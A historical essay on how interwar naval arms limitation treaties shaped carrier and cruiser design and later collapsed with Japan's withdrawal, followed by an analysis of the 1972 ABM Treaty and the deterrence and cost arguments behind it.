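The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Ships of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards the carrier ceiling, even if they were all flight deck, so a navy could build any number of them, as with cruisers. Goldman notes that people at the time did not think such a small carrier was feasible. Tangredi thinks American leaders never noticed the gap. The 1925 drawing fits this view, since its designers included a 10,000-ton ship in a study of how to divide the ceiling, although a ship of exactly that size would not have counted towards it.

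After building Akagi and Kaga, Japan had about 27,000 tons left of its 81,000-ton carrier allowance. In 1929 it laid down Ryūjō, which it had planned at about 8,000 tons so that it would not count toward the limit. To save weight, the first design had no armour and a single hangar. The navy then doubled the number of aircraft it wanted aboard to 48, and the builders had to put a second hangar on top of the first. The result was a narrow, top-heavy ship that needed several rounds of modification to make it stable, and the changes pushed it past 10,000 tons.

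The London treaty of April 1930 closed this gap by redefining a carrier as any surface warship designed only to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, on the naval weapons website NavWeaps). It also barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from having guns above 6.1 inches. Ryūjō and the older Hōshō now counted, which cut Japan's unused allowance from about 27,000 tons to roughly 12,000. Japan had accepted a poor design for Ryūjō to gain an exemption that ended about five months after work on the ship began. It then looked for another way round the ceiling, and in the mid-1930s it laid down two submarine tenders designed for quick conversion, which became the carriers Zuihō and Shōhō. A definition based on what a ship currently carried could not prevent this preparation for a breakout.

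At the Americans' request, the London treaty also opened a smaller gap by letting each navy fit landing decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. For the United States that was about 80,000 tons, enough for the eight 10,000-ton "flying-deck cruisers" Moffett had proposed, with guns forward and a flight deck aft, on the theory that they would count as cruisers. The General Board had rejected the idea in 1925, but it became more attractive when the London conference left the carrier ceiling at 135,000 tons. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1941), more than 73,000 tons of 6-inch cruisers were then still unbuilt and available for the purpose. The navy secretary asked Congress for $20 million to build one flying-deck cruiser as an experiment. Congress refused, and the navy never built any.

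### How much credit the treaty deserves

The military historian John Kuehn argues that the treaty made the US Navy more inventive. In an interview about his book *Agents of Innovation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009), he emphasises the ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific. A fleet sent to retake the Philippines from Japan could not count on having a base nearby, so the General Board planned one that could take its repair docks and air power with it. Kuehn's main examples are modernised battleships, floating dry docks and the flying-deck cruiser. None of these is an ordinary carrier, and the flying-deck cruiser was never built. He offers fairly strong evidence that the treaty shaped American planning, but much weaker evidence that it produced the carriers.

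The better argument for that concerns money and hulls. Goldman found that every building programme the General Board had sent to Congress since 1918 included at least one carrier, and Congress had authorised none of these carriers. The treaty gave the navy two enormous hulls, already under construction, and a ceiling it could present to Congress as what it needed to build to keep up with Britain. Friedman calls the treaty one of two "lucky breaks" for American naval aviation. In his view, nobody would have designed carriers as large as Lexington and Saratoga from scratch when carriers were so experimental.

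Congress was slow to fund carriers up to the ceiling, however. The navy laid down no new carrier until Ranger in 1931, and it filled its allowance only with Wasp, which it began in the treaty's last year. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concludes that naval strategists adjusted to the treaty limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress. France and Italy are further evidence that countries do not necessarily build up to a high ceiling. They were allowed 120,000 tons of carriers between them but built only one ship.

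The opposing view is that better aircraft and new ideas about using them would have produced carriers with or without a treaty. Much of this work was under way before 1922. Britain began developing torpedo bombers in 1916, and in 1918 it planned a carrier raid on the German fleet in harbour. Congress approved converting a coal ship into the carrier Langley in 1919, and that summer the General Board called aircraft "an essential arm of the fleet", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. In October 1925, two years before Lexington and Saratoga entered service, Admiral William Sims called the fast carrier "the capital ship of the future" (quoted in *Carrier Evolution IV*).

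*Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) names the Bureau of Aeronautics, the Naval War College and the General Board among the critical players in American naval aviation before the war. This argument about institutions does not quite imply that carriers would have developed without the treaty. Friedman considers the treaty a lucky break, along with war gaming. His *Winning a Future War* (2018) argues that games at the War College made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the navy's transformation.

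Officers learned from the games that aircraft were most effective in large numbers. One of those officers, Joseph Reeves, then took command of the planes on Langley. Under him, the crew wheeled each plane forward behind a wire barrier after it landed and left it on deck, so the next could land almost at once. Tangredi says that Reeves raised Langley's complement from 24 aircraft to 48, while Friedman says that the ship ended up operating about four times as many as before. This new way of handling aircraft was probably the most important American advance of the decade, and the treaty had played no part in the creation of the ship where it was developed. It had its full effect only on Lexington and Saratoga, which could operate about a hundred aircraft each.

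### Three navies under the same rules

The Washington Treaty gave Britain, the United States and Japan the same right to convert two capital ships into carriers and the same limit on the size of a carrier. Britain started with a long lead but had fallen behind both of the others by the late 1930s. *War on the Waves*, in Military Strategy Magazine, draws the usual conclusion that the three navies had similar technology but differed in how well their institutions could exploit it.

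Nothing in the treaty stopped the British from parking planes on deck. But the Royal Navy had handed its aircraft to the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and when it tested how many planes a carrier could operate, it deferred to the pilots, who did not want to land towards a row of parked aircraft. Reeves's pilots were US naval officers under his command, and he needed to operate many planes.

But the comparison is a less clean experiment than it looks, because the same rules applied to very different fleets. The United States and Japan had huge new hulls to convert and almost no old carriers. Britain had converted smaller ships from the war, and its six carriers of the early 1930s took up about 115,000 tons of its 135,000-ton cap. Although Britain had wanted the cap set that high, it was the first country the cap constrained. The treaty allowed it to replace the old carriers immediately, but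 as Friedman explains, the navy doubted that a government short of money would pay for this. The navy therefore kept ships it knew were obsolete, and could not start a large building programme until the cap lapsed at the end of 1936.

The treaty probably gave the United States and Japan large carriers several years sooner. Without it, both navies would most likely have built smaller carriers at first, and the American ones would have had to wait until Congress was willing to spend more. The treaty did not create the interest in carriers, and it cannot explain why the Americans learned to use them so much better than the British.

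This form of competition was not necessarily safer. The negotiators had wanted to make an attack across the Pacific harder, and carriers made it easier. Saratoga carried out a mock surprise attack on the Panama Canal in a 1929 exercise, and Lexington and Saratoga did the same to Pearl Harbor in 1932. According to Friedman, the high ceiling made possible the American and Japanese carrier forces that dominated the first months of the Pacific war.

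The delegates of 1922 could hardly have foreseen how important carriers would become, and had little reason to bargain hard over ships whose value was uncertain. Geoffrey Till's chapter in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) finds that even at the outbreak of war, the British, American and Japanese navies all underestimated naval air power, the British most and the Japanese least. According to The Naval Review, all three regarded the battleship's heavy guns as the ultimate expression of power at sea into 1942.

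## Closing the cruiser gap: the London treaties and the collapse of naval limits

To curb the cruiser race, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers as well in the London treaty of 22 April 1930. Since the failure at Geneva, a new Labour government in Britain had cut the navy's requirement from seventy cruisers to fifty, and the world economy had begun to collapse. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) credits the treaty to the slump and to a general determination not to repeat Geneva.

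The treaty sorted cruisers by their guns. A heavy cruiser had guns above 6.1 inches (and up to 8), and a light cruiser had guns of 6.1 inches or less. Either could still displace 10,000 tons. These are the limits for the end of 1936, from the text on NavWeaps:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (ships) | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
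| Heavy cruisers (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All of these (tons) | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The three powers also put off building new battleships until the end of 1936. Britain cut its battle fleet from 20 ships to 15, the United States from 18 to 15, and Japan from 10 to 9.

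Britain and the United States settled their old quarrel over large and small cruisers by fixing a rate at which the Americans could trade heavy cruisers for light ones. For each of their last three heavy cruisers that they gave up, the Americans could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If they gave up all three, they would have fifteen heavy cruisers, like Britain, and 338,998 tons of cruisers in all, against Britain's 339,000.

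American officers disagreed about whether light cruisers were worth having. Admiral Jones, who had claimed twenty-five 10,000-ton ships at Geneva, still wanted 8-inch guns. Hall reports that Captain Van Keuren, a ship design specialist, called the heavy cruiser "an artificial type which violates all the tenets of good design". Two admirals preferred a 10,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns, a design that became important later. Jones fell ill and sailed home in February.

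### The bargain with Japan

The Japanese navy demanded 70 per cent of the American tonnage in all smaller warships together, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines, according to the historian Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). The 70 per cent figure came from a planning rule that an attacking fleet had to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. An American fleet of 100 would be only 43 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet of 70, but 67 per cent stronger than a fleet of 60.

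Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, found a compromise in private talks. Japan would accept twelve heavy cruisers, with 60 per cent of the American tonnage, but the United States would delay the last three of its eighteen. It could not finish the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Since the treaty expired at the end of 1936, Japan would have at least 72 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage before 1936 and at least 68 per cent during that year. The Americans and British also let Tokyo know that they might sign without Japan. On 1 April the Japanese government accepted the compromise.

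France and Italy did not accept these limits. Italy insisted on equality with France, while France wanted a lead of at least 240,000 tons. France would not lower its figures without a security guarantee, which neither Britain nor the United States would give. Britain's safety in Europe depended on what France and Italy built, so the treaty included an "escalator clause" that let a party exceed its limits if new ships built by a country not bound by them threatened its security. The other two parties could then build more in proportion.

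The London limits did curb the cruiser race they were meant to stop. By Hall's account, Britain and the United States were about to start building cruisers well beyond those limits in 1929. Under the treaty, their fleets hardly changed in size until 1933. President Hoover claimed a saving of a billion dollars over six years, but he was comparing the treaty with the cost of matching Britain at the levels discussed in 1927, which Congress might never have funded. Hall thinks that governments as peaceable as Hoover's and Ramsay MacDonald's might have kept their navies nearly as small without a treaty.

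### Fifteen guns instead of eight or ten

With its twelve heavy cruisers built or under construction, Japan turned to light ones. In 1931 it laid down Mogami, the first of four ships, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and a declared displacement of 8,500 tons. Japan's older light cruisers mostly had seven 5.5-inch guns.

In July 1933 the United States funded four light cruisers of the full 10,000 tons, the first of the Brooklyn class, each with fifteen 6-inch guns. A planner at the British Admiralty warned that these ships would overshadow Japan's, forcing Japan to respond and Britain to follow. The British cabinet asked the American government to make them smaller. It refused outright, and in 1934 Britain ordered its first two Southampton-class cruisers, which each had twelve 6-inch guns and displaced 8,900 tons.

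The new ships showed that the line between heavy and light cruisers had little to do with fighting power. On the 1920s figures for shells and rates of fire, fifteen 6-inch guns would fire 3,000 to 4,500 pounds of shell in the time that ten 8-inch guns fired 2,500. The heavy cruiser kept its advantage at long range, but at closer range a Brooklyn was at least its equal. Now that the treaty rationed larger guns, effort had moved to increasing the number of guns on each ship, which remained unrestricted.

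The treaty explains only part of this. Some American officers wanted a 10,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns in January 1930, before the treaty was signed, because they thought it was the better design. But without a cap on heavy cruisers, their colleagues would probably have kept ordering 8-inch ships, and Japan had no comparable reason to put fifteen medium guns on one hull.

Japan had designed the Mogami class so that it could later replace the ships' triple 6.1-inch turrets with twin 8-inch ones. It made the change in 1939 and 1940, when the treaties no longer bound it, giving each ship ten 8-inch guns. Japan also gave 8-inch guns to Tone and Chikuma, which it had begun as light cruisers. The treaty had allowed Japan twelve heavy cruisers and the United States eighteen, but by December 1941 each country had eighteen.

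This was a breakout, meaning a rapid move past a limit by a party that has prepared for it while complying. It was not especially rapid, since the refit began about two years after the limits lapsed. The building schedule is clearer evidence of preparation. According to Hall, the Japanese programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, immediately after the limits ended. Japan also cheated while the limits were in force. It declared the heavy cruisers of the Nachi and Atago classes at 10,000 tons, but they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more.

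### The 600-ton exemption

The 1930 treaty exempted warships of between 600 and 2,000 tons from its limits only if they had no torpedo tubes, no gun above 6.1 inches, at most four guns above 3 inches, and a designed speed of 20 knots or less. The United States built two gunboats, Erie and Charleston, almost exactly to that description, and they posed little threat to other navies. Warships of 600 tons or less were exempt regardless of their weapons or speed.

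Japan had little destroyer tonnage left, so it tried to build small destroyers that would not count toward the treaty limit. Its Chidori-class torpedo boats carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes on an official displacement of 535 tons. A large Japanese destroyer of the time had twice as many guns but weighed about three times as much. On 12 March 1934 the third of the class, Tomozuru, capsized in a storm off Sasebo weeks after entering service, and 100 of the 113 men aboard died.

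Investigators found that the ship was badly top-heavy. The navy reduced the class's armament, checked the stability of the rest of the fleet, and had to alter many other ships, including Mogami. A typhoon in September 1935 then damaged several ships at sea and exposed weak hulls. By the time the navy finished correcting the Mogami class, the ships displaced about 11,000 tons instead of 8,500.

Some of the effort that moved into permitted ships was therefore wasted. Hall thinks the treaties helped Britain and the United States by encouraging Japanese designers to put so much weight into weapons. They had done the same with the small carrier Ryūjō. A rival that has to fit its ships under an awkward limit may be less dangerous than one that can build the ships it wants, although the negotiators had not planned this.

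### The pocket battleship

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty but was bound by the Versailles settlement of 1919. That settlement let it keep six armoured ships and replace them with ships of no more than 10,000 tons, which the victors expected to be slow vessels for coastal defence. In 1929 Germany instead laid down Deutschland, with diesel engines for long range and six 11-inch guns (ten-inch, according to Hall). British newspapers called it a pocket battleship. It could outgun any cruiser and outrun nearly every battleship, and it exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, though Germany did not admit this. Its guns would have made it a capital ship under the Washington treaty.

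France and Italy had kept the right to build some new battleships while the other powers could not. In 1932 France used this right to lay down Dunkerque, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons, largely in response to the German ships. Italy began two Littorio-class battleships in 1934, and France followed with Richelieu in 1935. The German ships, designed around the limits of the Versailles treaty, had helped restart competition in battleships, the category that the Washington treaty had limited most successfully.

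The pocket battleship proved less formidable in battle than it had seemed. In December 1939 one British heavy cruiser and two light cruisers fought Admiral Graf Spee off the River Plate and drove it into harbour, and its captain later scuttled it. Hall uses the battle to argue that buying more ships was often better than buying stronger ones.

### The treaty of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed a second London treaty on 25 March 1936. Its text, reproduced as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, drops all limits on the number of ships and on total tonnage. Instead, it sets qualitative limits and requires each navy to announce its building programme every year and send the details of each new ship at least four months before laying it down.

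The most inventive provision dealt with the boundary between cruisers and battleships. Until 1943, no signatory could start building a heavy cruiser, a light cruiser above 8,000 tons, or a capital ship of between 8,000 and 17,500 tons. Both the old treaty cruiser and the pocket battleship fell within this 9,500-ton gap. Naval Gazing explains that the lower limit on capital ships was meant to stop anyone from building something like a treaty cruiser and calling it a capital ship.

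A band like this has an advantage over the single line of 1922, because a navy that wants slightly more than the largest permitted cruiser has to pay for a ship more than twice as large and cannot move up a category by adding a few hundred tons. But the band did not stop navies from building right up to its lower edge. Britain's next large class of cruisers, the Fijis, had twelve 6-inch guns on a nominal 8,000 tons.

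The band was tested only briefly before the war, and the treaty let parties escape its limits in several ways. A party could return to 10,000-ton cruisers if another country's cruiser building threatened its security. If a country outside the treaty built ships that broke the limits on battleships, carriers or submarines, any party could depart from most of the limits after three months' notice.

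Japan had not signed the treaty. The 14-inch limit on battleship guns required every Washington power to accept it by April 1937, and when Japan declined, the limit went back to 16 inches. Britain kept 14-inch guns on the new battleships it had already begun, while the United States switched to 16-inch guns for its own. In November 1937 Japan laid down Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns. Japan would not tell the other powers what it was building, and in 1938 they raised their own limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. The treaty also required signatories to give four months' notice before altering a ship in a way that moved it into another category. If Japan had signed, it would have had to disclose the refit of the Mogami class in advance.

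### The political cost in Japan

The Japanese navy saw the 1930 treaty as a repeat of the insult of 1922, this time in the kinds of ship where Japan was strongest. Japan already had 74 per cent of American strength in the smaller warships and more than 80 per cent in heavy cruisers, so the treaty mostly required it to keep its fleet at the same size while the Americans built. Admiral Katō Kanji, who was responsible for war plans as chief of the Naval General Staff, complained that Japan had received "only the crust of a pie without filling", according to Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer.

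Some of Katō's objections were practical. The staff planned to use submarines to help capture the Philippines and to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific, and 52,700 tons was a third less than it had asked for. But he also told a colleague that the real issue was Japan's prestige. He believed that every country had a right to equal armaments, so even 70 per cent was a concession, and no adjustment of tonnage could have met that objection.

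Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled him. In March 1930 Hamaguchi told the navy's vice-minister that "though I lose my life itself, this decision is unshakable". Katō tried to appeal to the emperor, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, and his opposition led to a claim that, by signing, the cabinet had violated the emperor's supreme command of the armed forces. The emperor still ratified the treaty on 2 October. In November an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of the wound the following year.

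Hall reports that the government had also promised the navy more money in return for its consent, and that the treaty's supporters told the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, that Japan could make up for missing ships with better equipment, harder training and more air power. No treaty limited land-based aircraft. In December 1941 Japanese naval bombers based in Indochina sank the British capital ships Prince of Wales and Repulse. The navy would no doubt have developed bombers anyway, but the treaty gave it a strong reason to favour them.

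*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes the dispute as a "violent collision" inside the navy. The treaty's supporters won the vote but later lost control of the navy. In 1933 the navy forced senior officers who had backed the treaty to retire early, and new regulations gave the naval staff, rather than the cabinet, control over the size of the fleet.

The limits had also begun to constrain Japan more than the United States. At the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its total, while the United States was 157,280 tons below. President Roosevelt had started building up to the limit, partly to create jobs, and in March 1934 Congress authorised 102 more ships. The treaties allowed the American fleet to grow every year but gave Japan no permitted way to match it. The ratios had been easier for Japan to accept in the 1920s, when Congress refused to pay for ships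 and the United States did not use its full share.

Japanese demands rose accordingly. In 1932 Japan asked for eight battleships to every eleven American ones, ten heavy cruisers to every twelve, and equality in everything else. By 1934 it wanted a "common upper limit", a single ceiling under which each major navy could build as it liked. Britain and the United States refused because they had to divide their fleets between oceans, so equality would have made Japan dominant in the western Pacific. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. At the London conference a year later it again asked for equality, along with the abolition of battleships and aircraft carriers, and its delegates left on 15 January 1936.

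### Too narrow or too broad?

Hall concludes that the system's collapse showed the weakness of limits that were "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". On this view, the London negotiators were right to extend the limits but did not extend them far enough.

The European evidence fits his argument well. The Soviet navy worried Germany, Germany worried France, and France worried Britain, so a country with a small fleet outside the limits could worry one with a large fleet inside them. France kept more than 80,000 tons of submarines while Britain was limited to 52,700. In early 1931 France and Italy reached an agreement that might have brought them under the limits, but it collapsed within weeks when news of a planned customs union between Germany and Austria alarmed the French. Germany, which the naval treaties did not cover, built the pocket battleship.

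The Pacific evidence suggests the opposite. Every limit applied to Japan, yet it brought the system down. Hall himself says that the London ratios "completed the damage begun at Washington" and that the treaties hastened the polarisation of Japanese politics. He is also scathing about the ratio, which insulted Japan without giving Britain or the United States the means to fight near its coast, because they had promised not to build bases there. If the 1930 conference had not limited cruisers, Katō would have lacked his strongest grievance, and the officers who supported limitation might have kept their posts.

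This argument also has limits. Oh (2025) asks why Japan accepted an inferior ratio and kept to it from 1921 to 1930, even though the Western powers had rejected Japan's proposal for a statement of racial equality in 1919 and the United States had shut out Japanese immigrants in 1924. Resentment of the ratio was evidently not enough to make Japan leave. Something changed around 1930, but the depression, the London treaty and the Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria all came within about two years, so their effects are very hard to separate. The army, which no naval treaty covered, took Manchuria on its own initiative.

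Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, instead blames the inability of Japan's civilian leaders to overrule the navy, since a navy can be expected to oppose a treaty it thinks endangers the country. Fatton traces this weakness to the nineteenth century, long before the London treaty. But the fight over ratification made it much worse, because the navy responded by taking control of the fleet's size away from the cabinet.

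Extending the limits to more types of ship probably made them collapse sooner, although Japan might well have left by the late 1930s anyway. If cruisers had stayed unlimited, though, Britain and the United States would have kept quarrelling. If they had then started a full cruiser race, Japan could not have kept up, which would have given Katō a different grievance.

Hall is right that the gaps did harm, but closing each one required the powers to agree again on who would be inferior to whom. The qualitative rules of 1936 required no such agreement, but they limited much less. Extending the limits to more types of ship also put the existing ones at risk, because notice from one party ended the Washington treaty for all. When Japan left over a ratio that the 1930 London treaty had extended to cruisers, the limits on battleship numbers lapsed as well.

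## The ABM Treaty: limiting missile defence to keep deterrence stable

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that neither superpower would attack if both could always hit back. In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. A government with that ability can deter an attack without missile defences, but it may lose the ability if its rival builds them.

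Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and one of them builds 100 interceptors that never miss. If the other launches all its missiles, 900 warheads still arrive, so the shield is close to useless. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the other has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the shield can stop them all. A 1985 report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, archived by FAS, calls this kind of retaliation "ragged". The country without a shield can foresee this outcome, which gives it a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis.

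It follows that a moderately effective defence is the most dangerous kind. According to the FAS report, the existing situation, with thousands of warheads and almost no defences, was fairly stable, and near-perfect defences on both sides would be too. But moving from one to the other might take many years, and a crisis could come in the meantime.

The effect of interceptors also depends on what they protect. Interceptors around missile silos help a country retaliate, so they ought to make a first strike against it less attractive. But a rival may take them for the beginnings of a national shield and build more missiles as a precaution.

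### What a shield would cost

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy a system called Nike-X. Congress had put up about $168 million to prepare for production, which the administration had not asked for. Robert McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, argued against using it to defend cities from the Soviet Union. He compared a lighter shield, at $9.9 billion, with a heavier one at $19.4 billion, and expected the real costs to be 50 to 100 per cent higher. These are his estimates of American deaths in an all-out war in 1976, in millions:

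| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 80 |
| Lighter shield, no Soviet reaction | 15 | 15 |
| Heavier shield, no Soviet reaction | 10 | 5 |
| Lighter shield, Soviet reaction | 90 | 75 |
| Heavier shield, Soviet reaction | 75 | 70 |

McNamara had in mind a Soviet reaction of 200 new mobile missiles against the lighter shield, or 650 against the heavier one, and he thought some such reaction was virtually certain. The 200 missiles would have offset most of the protection provided by the lighter shield's 2,300 interceptors. Soviet planners had to worry that the heavier shield would cut the number of people they could kill in retaliation from 80 million to 5 million (right-hand column).

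McNamara's figures give less support to the idea that a shield tempts its owner to strike first in a crisis. This comparison counts only American deaths and assumes there are none if peace continues. Without a shield, striking first is better than waiting once the chance of a Soviet attack exceeds 80%. The heavier shield lowers that threshold to 50%, but the lighter one raises it to 100%, so striking first is never better. McNamara warned that the estimates were very sensitive to small changes in the forces, so we shouldn't rely on them heavily. His main argument against the shield was that it would set off an arms race and leave Americans no safer.

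Overwhelming a missile shield was cheap because one missile could carry several warheads. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile with one warhead costs $10 million, an interceptor and its share of the radars cost $5 million, and each interceptor stops one warhead. The defender must then spend another $5 million for each warhead the attacker adds, while adding a warhead to a missile costs the attacker much less than buying another missile.

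| Warheads on the missile | Cost of the missile ($ million) | Cost of interceptors to stop it ($ million) | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | $0.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | $1.25 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | $2.50 |

The defender can afford the race only if each missile carries a single warhead. Real defences would have done worse than the table shows. An American plan of 1959 called for firing three interceptors at each incoming missile, which would triple the figures in the third column. Short-range interceptors also have to be near the city they protect before the war starts, while the attacker can choose targets at the last moment. If an attacker adds ten warheads that could go to any of 25 cities, the defender needs ten more interceptors at every city, or 250 in total. Long-range interceptors could cover wider areas, but they had to work above the atmosphere, where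 light decoys fly just like warheads and nuclear explosions can blind radars.

McNamara reported that the United States had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other ways to get through defences. He thought a full Soviet shield would cost $20 to $25 billion.

McNamara's own cost comparison, however, favoured offence only under some assumptions. If Soviet leaders believed that the prospect of 22 million American deaths was enough to deter an American attack, they could offset each $4 of American defence with $1 of missiles. At 44 million deaths the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. Whether offence was cheaper therefore depended on what Soviet leaders believed, which nobody in Washington could measure. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* (1985) recounts that supporters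 of the shield argued the Soviet Union could not afford such a race. McNamara's argument could hold even if offence cost more, provided the Soviet government was willing to pay.

Many people drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same reasoning. If missile defences made rivals build missiles, banning those defences should remove a reason to build them. The treaty's preamble says that limits on missile defence "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) quotes two more optimistic views: a prediction from the time that, without an American missile defence, the Soviet Union would have "little excuse" to build more missile sites, and Jerome Wiesner's hope that American restraint might start a "peace race".

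McNamara's argument that a missile shield can cause a missile build-up does not imply that having no shield would prevent one. A government may still build up its missiles for prestige, to attack the other side's missiles, or because its factories are already making them.

### How the two sides came to agree

The Soviet government did not at first see why anyone would limit a defensive weapon. In June 1967 McNamara explained the problem to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

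Three months later McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin shield after all, called Sentinel and supposedly aimed at China. The University of Toronto Libraries' *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* records his warning in the same speech that a heavy shield would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to cancel it out. The physicist Richard Garwin, in an account held by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the decision to the coming election, in which President Johnson expected the Republicans to accuse him of leaving Americans unprotected.

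Sentinel would have put nuclear-armed interceptors outside major cities, and the public objected strongly. In March 1969 President Nixon kept the hardware but renamed the system Safeguard and made guarding missile silos its main purpose. Scientists pointed out that the system depended on a few large radars that were much easier to destroy than the silos. Support for Safeguard was so weak that the Senate's vote that August was tied.

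The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*, the Americans proposed in 1970 that each side should defend only its capital. The Soviet Union accepted, but the Americans then tried to back out and asked for more sites. The Soviet delegation then wanted a treaty on defences alone. The Americans refused because they thought it made no sense to limit defences while offensive missiles multiplied. The two sides compromised on a permanent treaty limiting defences but only a five-year freeze on missile launchers.

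### The terms

The ABM Treaty (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy) forbade each party to defend its whole territory, or even to provide "a base for such a defense". As exceptions, each country could have one site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each. Each site had to fit within a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept the one at its silo field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each could switch to the other kind of site once.

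Besides capping the number of interceptors, the treaty set many qualitative limits. Neither side could develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and it prohibited giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles. An agreed statement also banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Otherwise a country could have kept to 100 interceptors but put several warheads on each, as it did with its offensive missiles.

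The treaty covered radars as thoroughly as interceptors. A country can build interceptors out of sight in a factory, but a large radar takes years to build and is easy to see by satellite, so radars were the best early sign that a country was preparing to break out of the treaty's limits. The treaty limited the number and power of radars at the permitted sites. It also required new early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outwards, so that they would be of little use in directing a battle over the interior.

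The parties verified compliance through "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal anything from them. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with suspicions and ambiguities about compliance. The treaty had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The notice had to say what those events were.

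The ABM ceiling was very low compared with the threat. McNamara had projected that the Soviet Union would have between 1,083 and 1,608 missile warheads in 1976, and a hundred perfect interceptors could have stopped only 6 to 9 per cent of them. The carrier ceilings of 1922 left room for fleets to grow because they were far above what the navies had, whereas the ABM ceiling was too low for a defence worth paying for.

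### Grand Forks and Moscow

Neither country made full use of its allowance for long. The United States activated its 100 interceptors at Grand Forks in October 1975 and shut the site down within months. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* (2020) attributes the closure to the cost of running the site for so little protection.

The Soviet Union kept and modernised its defence of Moscow, as the treaty allowed. But *SALT Implications of BMD Options*, an American defence paper of about 1979, noted that Moscow had 64 interceptors when the treaty was signed and that the Soviets had not tried to reach the limit of 100. By the treaty's reasoning, shielding a city and its leaders was worse than shielding silos, but with so few interceptors the choice of site hardly mattered.

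The treaty may only have stopped the superpowers from building something that did not work. McNamara thought that if the United States had deployed the system proposed in 1959, at a cost of $13 to $14 billion, the country would have had to tear most of it out almost before it was ready. Congress was also unlikely to pay for all of the later Safeguard system.

But Grand Forks was useless partly because it was the only site, and neither government had been ready to give up on defence without an agreement. McNamara expected that any missile defence against the Soviet Union, once begun, would end up costing about $40 billion over ten years, because undefended cities such as Tampa and Sacramento would demand protection too. The treaty gave both governments a reason to refuse such demands, and that may have been its largest effect on spending.

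### Did the competition move into research?

The treaty allowed laboratory research on any kind of missile defence, and field tests of fixed, land-based systems. The ceiling on heavy cruisers had pushed navies towards light ones, but the ban on deploying missile defences did not at first push American money into research. According to *SALT Implications of BMD Options*, American spending on developing defensive systems fell from about $800 million a year in the late 1960s to slightly over $100 million in 1980, in 1980 dollars. Spending on more advanced technology fell by half, from about $200 million.

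Soviet effort seems to have grown slowly but steadily. The paper estimated it by asking what the same programmes would have cost the United States, which is a rough method. By this measure, the Soviet system-development effort went from half the American level in the late 1960s to perhaps five times the American level in 1980. Nearly all of that change came from American cuts, since the figures imply that the Soviet effort rose only from about $400 million to $500 million.

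The treaty seems to have reduced American research because there was no prospect of using the results, while the Soviet programme went on much as before. Neither outcome is a good example of displacement, but the aim of American work did shift from protecting cities to protecting silos. Silos are easier to defend because they can survive a near miss and the defence can succeed even if some are destroyed.

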